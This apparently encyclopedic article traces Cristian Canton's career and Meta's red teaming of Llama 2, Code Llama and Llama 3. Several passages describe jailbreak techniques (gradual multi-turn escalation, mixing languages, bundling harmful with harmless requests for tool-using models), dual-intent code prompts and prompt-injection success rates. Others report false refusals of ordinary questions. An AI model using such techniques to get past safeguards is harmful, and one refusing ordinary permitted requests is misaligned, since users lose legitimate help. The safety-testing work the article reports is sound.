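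Meta responded by asking developers to test their own applications. Its 2023 guide recommends a diverse red team, subject experts to judge the answers, and regular retesting. This makes sense because only the developer knows what a product is for, but few developers could assemble anything like 350 testers. Developers who start from the base model, which has no chat training, have more to do. Meta deliberately filtered the model's training data lightly, partly so that the model could be used to detect hate speech. In one automated test, the largest base model produced toxic text about 25% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version.

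Critics also point out that red teaming doesn't oblige a company to act on what it finds. Meta acted on many of its findings, and it held back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had not had time to test it sufficiently. But Meta decided for itself how much testing was sufficient, and it published no level of gamma that a model had to reach. That matters more for a model with downloadable weights, because Meta can release a safer version later but can't fix the copies people already have.

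## After Llama 2: later models and the move to Barcelona

In August 2023, a month after Llama 2, Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring et al., 2023) lists Canton sixteenth of 26 authors. The order isn't alphabetical, and his name appears in a run with those of Ivan Evtimov, Joanna Bitton and Aaron Grattafiori, who all worked on red teaming at Meta. He therefore probably contributed to the safety work rather than to the model's coding ability, though this is only an inference from the byline.

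### Testing a model that writes code

Meta ran three red-team exercises on Code Llama with 25 employees, including specialists in malware and in attacking computer systems. They looked closely at "dual intent" prompts, which are requests for code with both honest and malicious uses. The model refused to help write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. But it agreed to write a script that encrypts every file in a user's home directory, because someone might want that for a harmless reason. Llama 2 had the same difficulty with questions about Ponzi schemes.

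Some testers doubted that the risk was serious. One argued that "producing source code isn't the actual gap" for attackers, and another pointed out that malicious code was already easy to find online. These doubts suited Meta, which was publishing the model's weights. But Rozière and colleagues also included the first tester's warning that a model could help unskilled attackers improve their scripts step by step. The testers were judging the models of 2023, so their doubts don't apply to later ones.

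Meta took the testers' requests for malicious code from these exercises, gave them to both Code Llama and ChatGPT, and scored the answers with Llama 2's safety reward model. Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer. The comparison probably favoured Code Llama, because it had learned from Llama 2's outputs and the scoring model had been trained to Meta's own standards. The paper's account of the exercises doesn't include gamma, Meta's measure for Llama 2.

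Meta also asked the testers to look for false refusals, which users had complained about in Llama 2, and they found a few. The model could refuse to answer "Can you tell me how to kill a process?", an ordinary question about stopping a program, and rephrasing it as "How do I kill a process?" could solve the problem. Longer training on the safety-focused data also tended to make the model worse at programming.

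### Meta disperses the Responsible AI team

On 18 November 2023, Meta confirmed that it was dispersing its Responsible AI team among other groups. Most members would move to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). The news site The Information had first reported the change, based on an internal post. Meta said it wanted the staff to be closer to the development of its core products, and that those who moved to generative AI would still support responsible AI work across the company.

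The Responsible AI team had been reorganised before. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* mentions a series of earlier shake-ups, and in June 2022 Meta announced that the team would join its Social Impact team (Meta, 2022). Meta gave a similar reason for that wider reorganisation, saying that a central AI organisation had influence but found it hard to work closely with product teams. The argument has some merit, since a safety team outside product development may learn of problems late. But staff who report to a product group may find it harder to delay that group's launch. Neither report covers how the change affected testing.

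It is unclear how the dispersal affected Canton. Pompeu Fabra's biography for a 2024 festival still lists him as head of Meta's Responsible AI organisation. A biography for a workshop that September lists the same role and includes that he had recently taken on "all aspects" of responsible AI for generative AI. The simplest explanation is that he moved to generative AI with most of his staff and kept his title. But speakers often supply their own biographies and reuse old ones, so these are weak evidence of how many people he still managed.

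### Llama 3: colleagues present the work

Canton lectured in 2023 on how Meta red-teamed Llama 2, but Grattafiori, Evtimov, Bitton and Maya Pavlova presented the red team's work on Llama 3 at DEF CON on 9 August 2024. InfoconDB's *Taming the Beast* (2024) has an abstract of the 45-minute talk, and Handelman's *DEF CON 32* (2024) links to a recording on the convention's YouTube channel.

The speakers' biographies are the best evidence of who directed the testing. Evtimov had been technical lead for the red teaming of both Llama 3 and Code Llama. Grattafiori, a lead for AI red teaming, had spent more than six years running the team that staged break-ins and ransomware attacks against Meta's own computer systems. The other three worked in the GenAI Trust & Safety group, which fits Meta's statement that most Responsible AI staff would move to generative AI. Bitton, an original member of Canton's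 red team, provided some continuity, but a security specialist now helped lead work that had grown out of content moderation. According to the abstract, the speakers would cover which lessons from security apply to AI and which don't.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) gives a fuller account. It lists Canton and all four speakers among the "core contributors", who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. The list is ordered by first name, which is why Aaron Grattafiori comes first. It doesn't specify what Canton did, so the methods are best credited to the people who presented them.

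The team tested the model's abilities separately and then in combination. It found that long conversations generally led to more harmful answers than single prompts. A tester could start with a nearly harmless request and ask for slightly more each time, and once the model had begun to break the rules, it often had trouble recovering. Mixing languages in one conversation also weakened its safeguards. Early versions with access to tools such as web search sometimes carried out a harmful request if it was bundled with harmless ones.

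| | Llama 2 | Code Llama | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | More than 350 people, including contractors and vendors | 25 Meta employees | Specialists in security, content and languages; no number given |
| Main subject | Answers in English | Code | Long conversations, several languages, tool use |
| Main figures | Gamma; share of old attacks that still worked | Safety scores from Llama 2's reward model | Violation and false-refusal rates on internal tests |

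The Llama 3 figures came from benchmarks, some of them built from the red team's findings. Canton had told his audience in 2023 that benchmarks give an incomplete picture. Adding the red team's findings is a sensible way to make them more complete, because Meta can then check every later version for a weakness that one tester found. But the benchmarks were private. Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the results and therefore did not name the competing models. The red-teaming section for Llama 3 has no figure like gamma, so readers can't tell how quickly a skilled tester could break the final model.

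Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. Compared with using Llama 3 alone, checking both in English cut violating responses by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%. In French, it cut violating responses by 59% and raised false refusals by 29%. Even a doubling could still mean few false refusals if Llama 3 alone produced few. Meta found the same trade-off when it trained Llama 2, but developers can now choose whether to add the filter.

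### Testing for dangerous uses

Meta described how it tested Llama 3 for weapons risks, whereas for Llama 2 it had reported only that its findings on weapons were "marginal". In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, scientific papers and the ability to run code. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and found no significant difference between the groups. Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk. It did not publish the number of teams or their scores, so it is hard to know how large an effect the study could have missed.

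A second study tested whether Llama 3 helped people attack computer systems. The 62 volunteers, half of them experts, first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one using Llama 3 as well. The model made no significant difference. Since everyone used it second, practice should have made it look more useful than it was, which slightly strengthens the result if the two attacks were equally difficult. In 43 test runs where Llama 3 attacked a machine on its own, it never broke in.

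Other results were less reassuring. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, worked against the largest Llama 3 model 21.7% of the time. On average, Llama 3 was more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro, but less vulnerable than the open model Mixtral. The largest model also complied with 10.4% of requests to run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the next largest.

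### Finding risks and measuring them

According to an undated Meta job advertisement, *AI Research Scientist, Generative AI Red Teaming*, the red team "aims to measure GenAI models' safety (in particular Llama models)" and to speed up AI development worldwide. In his lecture, Canton had instead presented red teaming as a way to explore rare failures that measurement misses. The job requires a doctorate and experience publishing research, while a background in adversarial machine learning is only preferred.

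This may reflect a real change, since a company that releases a new model every few months needs results it can compare. But the evidence is one advertisement for one research post, and the contrast is easy to overstate because Meta was already measuring progress with gamma in 2023 and the Llama 3 paper still puts discovering risks first.

The two aims also compete for testers' time, and Meta addressed this with automation. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, October 2024) describes a system that tests models for known weaknesses so that people can concentrate on finding new ones, the part of the job that Canton had stressed. Canton is eighth of the ten authors, who also include all four DEF CON speakers. Pavlova and Erik Brinkman are joint first authors, and the paper lists Evtimov and Grattafiori as advisers, so there is no reason to treat the method as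 Canton's.

### A return to deepfakes

Canton's own talk that autumn was about deepfakes, his earlier subject. He gave a keynote titled "Deep Fakes: quo vadis?" (Latin for "where are you going?") at TWYN, a workshop on trustworthy computer vision and deepfakes, which ECCV's *TWYN* (2024) dates to 30 September 2024. He had used the phrase a year earlier in his Llama 2 lecture, where he called for investment in data, research and partnerships on a slide headed "Quo vadis, Responsible AI?"

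According to the abstract, the keynote would trace manipulated media from the first deep-learning fakes to generative AI and discuss open problems. TWYN's website has neither slides nor a recording. The abstract is too general to show whether he thought detectors had improved since the 2020 contest.

### The move to Barcelona

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced on 2 June 2025 that Canton would become its associate director, succeeding Josep M. Martorell, who had held the post for nine years. The centre had more than 1,300 employees, over 320 of them researchers working on AI. Six days earlier, Meta had split its AI staff into a products team and a unit for Llama and other core technology. Axios reported in *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) that no executives were leaving as part of the change, and no evidence links it to Canton's departure.

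The centre credited him with a key role in making successive versions of Llama reliable and secure. His authorship of the Llama papers is evidence that he had a role, but not of how large it was. The announcement is not a careful description of the models, because it calls Llama free for research and non-commercial purposes, although Meta had allowed commercial use since Llama 2.

Canton spoke to Ara shortly before he started. Asked whether Europe had fallen behind in AI, he said it had a "very interesting regulatory framework" that would let it build responsible and inclusive AI. He said other parts of the world were more lax because they wanted to move fast, and that "sometimes it's not about winning, but about doing things the right way". He accepted that this could mean arriving a little later.

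He mentioned Facebook's models only as an example of very large, well-funded ones, and he didn't pass judgment on Meta. He also didn't name a law or explain what regulators should require, and he had good reason to speak well of Europe because he was about to help run a major research centre there. The interview doesn't cover red teaming, Llama or safety testing, though he may have discussed them elsewhere in the Catalan or Spanish press.

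He spoke to Ara mostly about the centre's future. He wanted to bring its scattered AI projects together, work more with companies, and help Europe make its own chips to depend less on a few large manufacturers. He said he had left Catalonia because the opportunities were abroad, and had returned partly in the hope that others would not have to leave. In 2026, a speaker page for the New European Bauhaus festival still listed him as associate director, overseeing the deployment of the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer and the centre's shift towards AI.

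### Meta's safety testing since he left

Meta now does much of this work in Superintelligence Labs, its division for advanced AI. Cyrus Nikolaidis, an engineer and core contributor to Llama 3, writes on his website that he joined the division in June 2025 to work on safety evaluations and monitoring. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, he helped create new benchmarks for harmful content and worked on monitoring the model in use. Monitoring can catch failures that testers did not anticipate, but only after the model has reached users. Meta also published a preparedness report on the model.

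In June 2026 Meta also hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of Virtue AI, and other members of the start-up's staff. Virtue AI sold automated red teaming and software that blocks harmful behaviour while an AI system is running. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* linked the hires to concern about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. Li and Song report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo reports to the head of FAIR, Meta's research lab.
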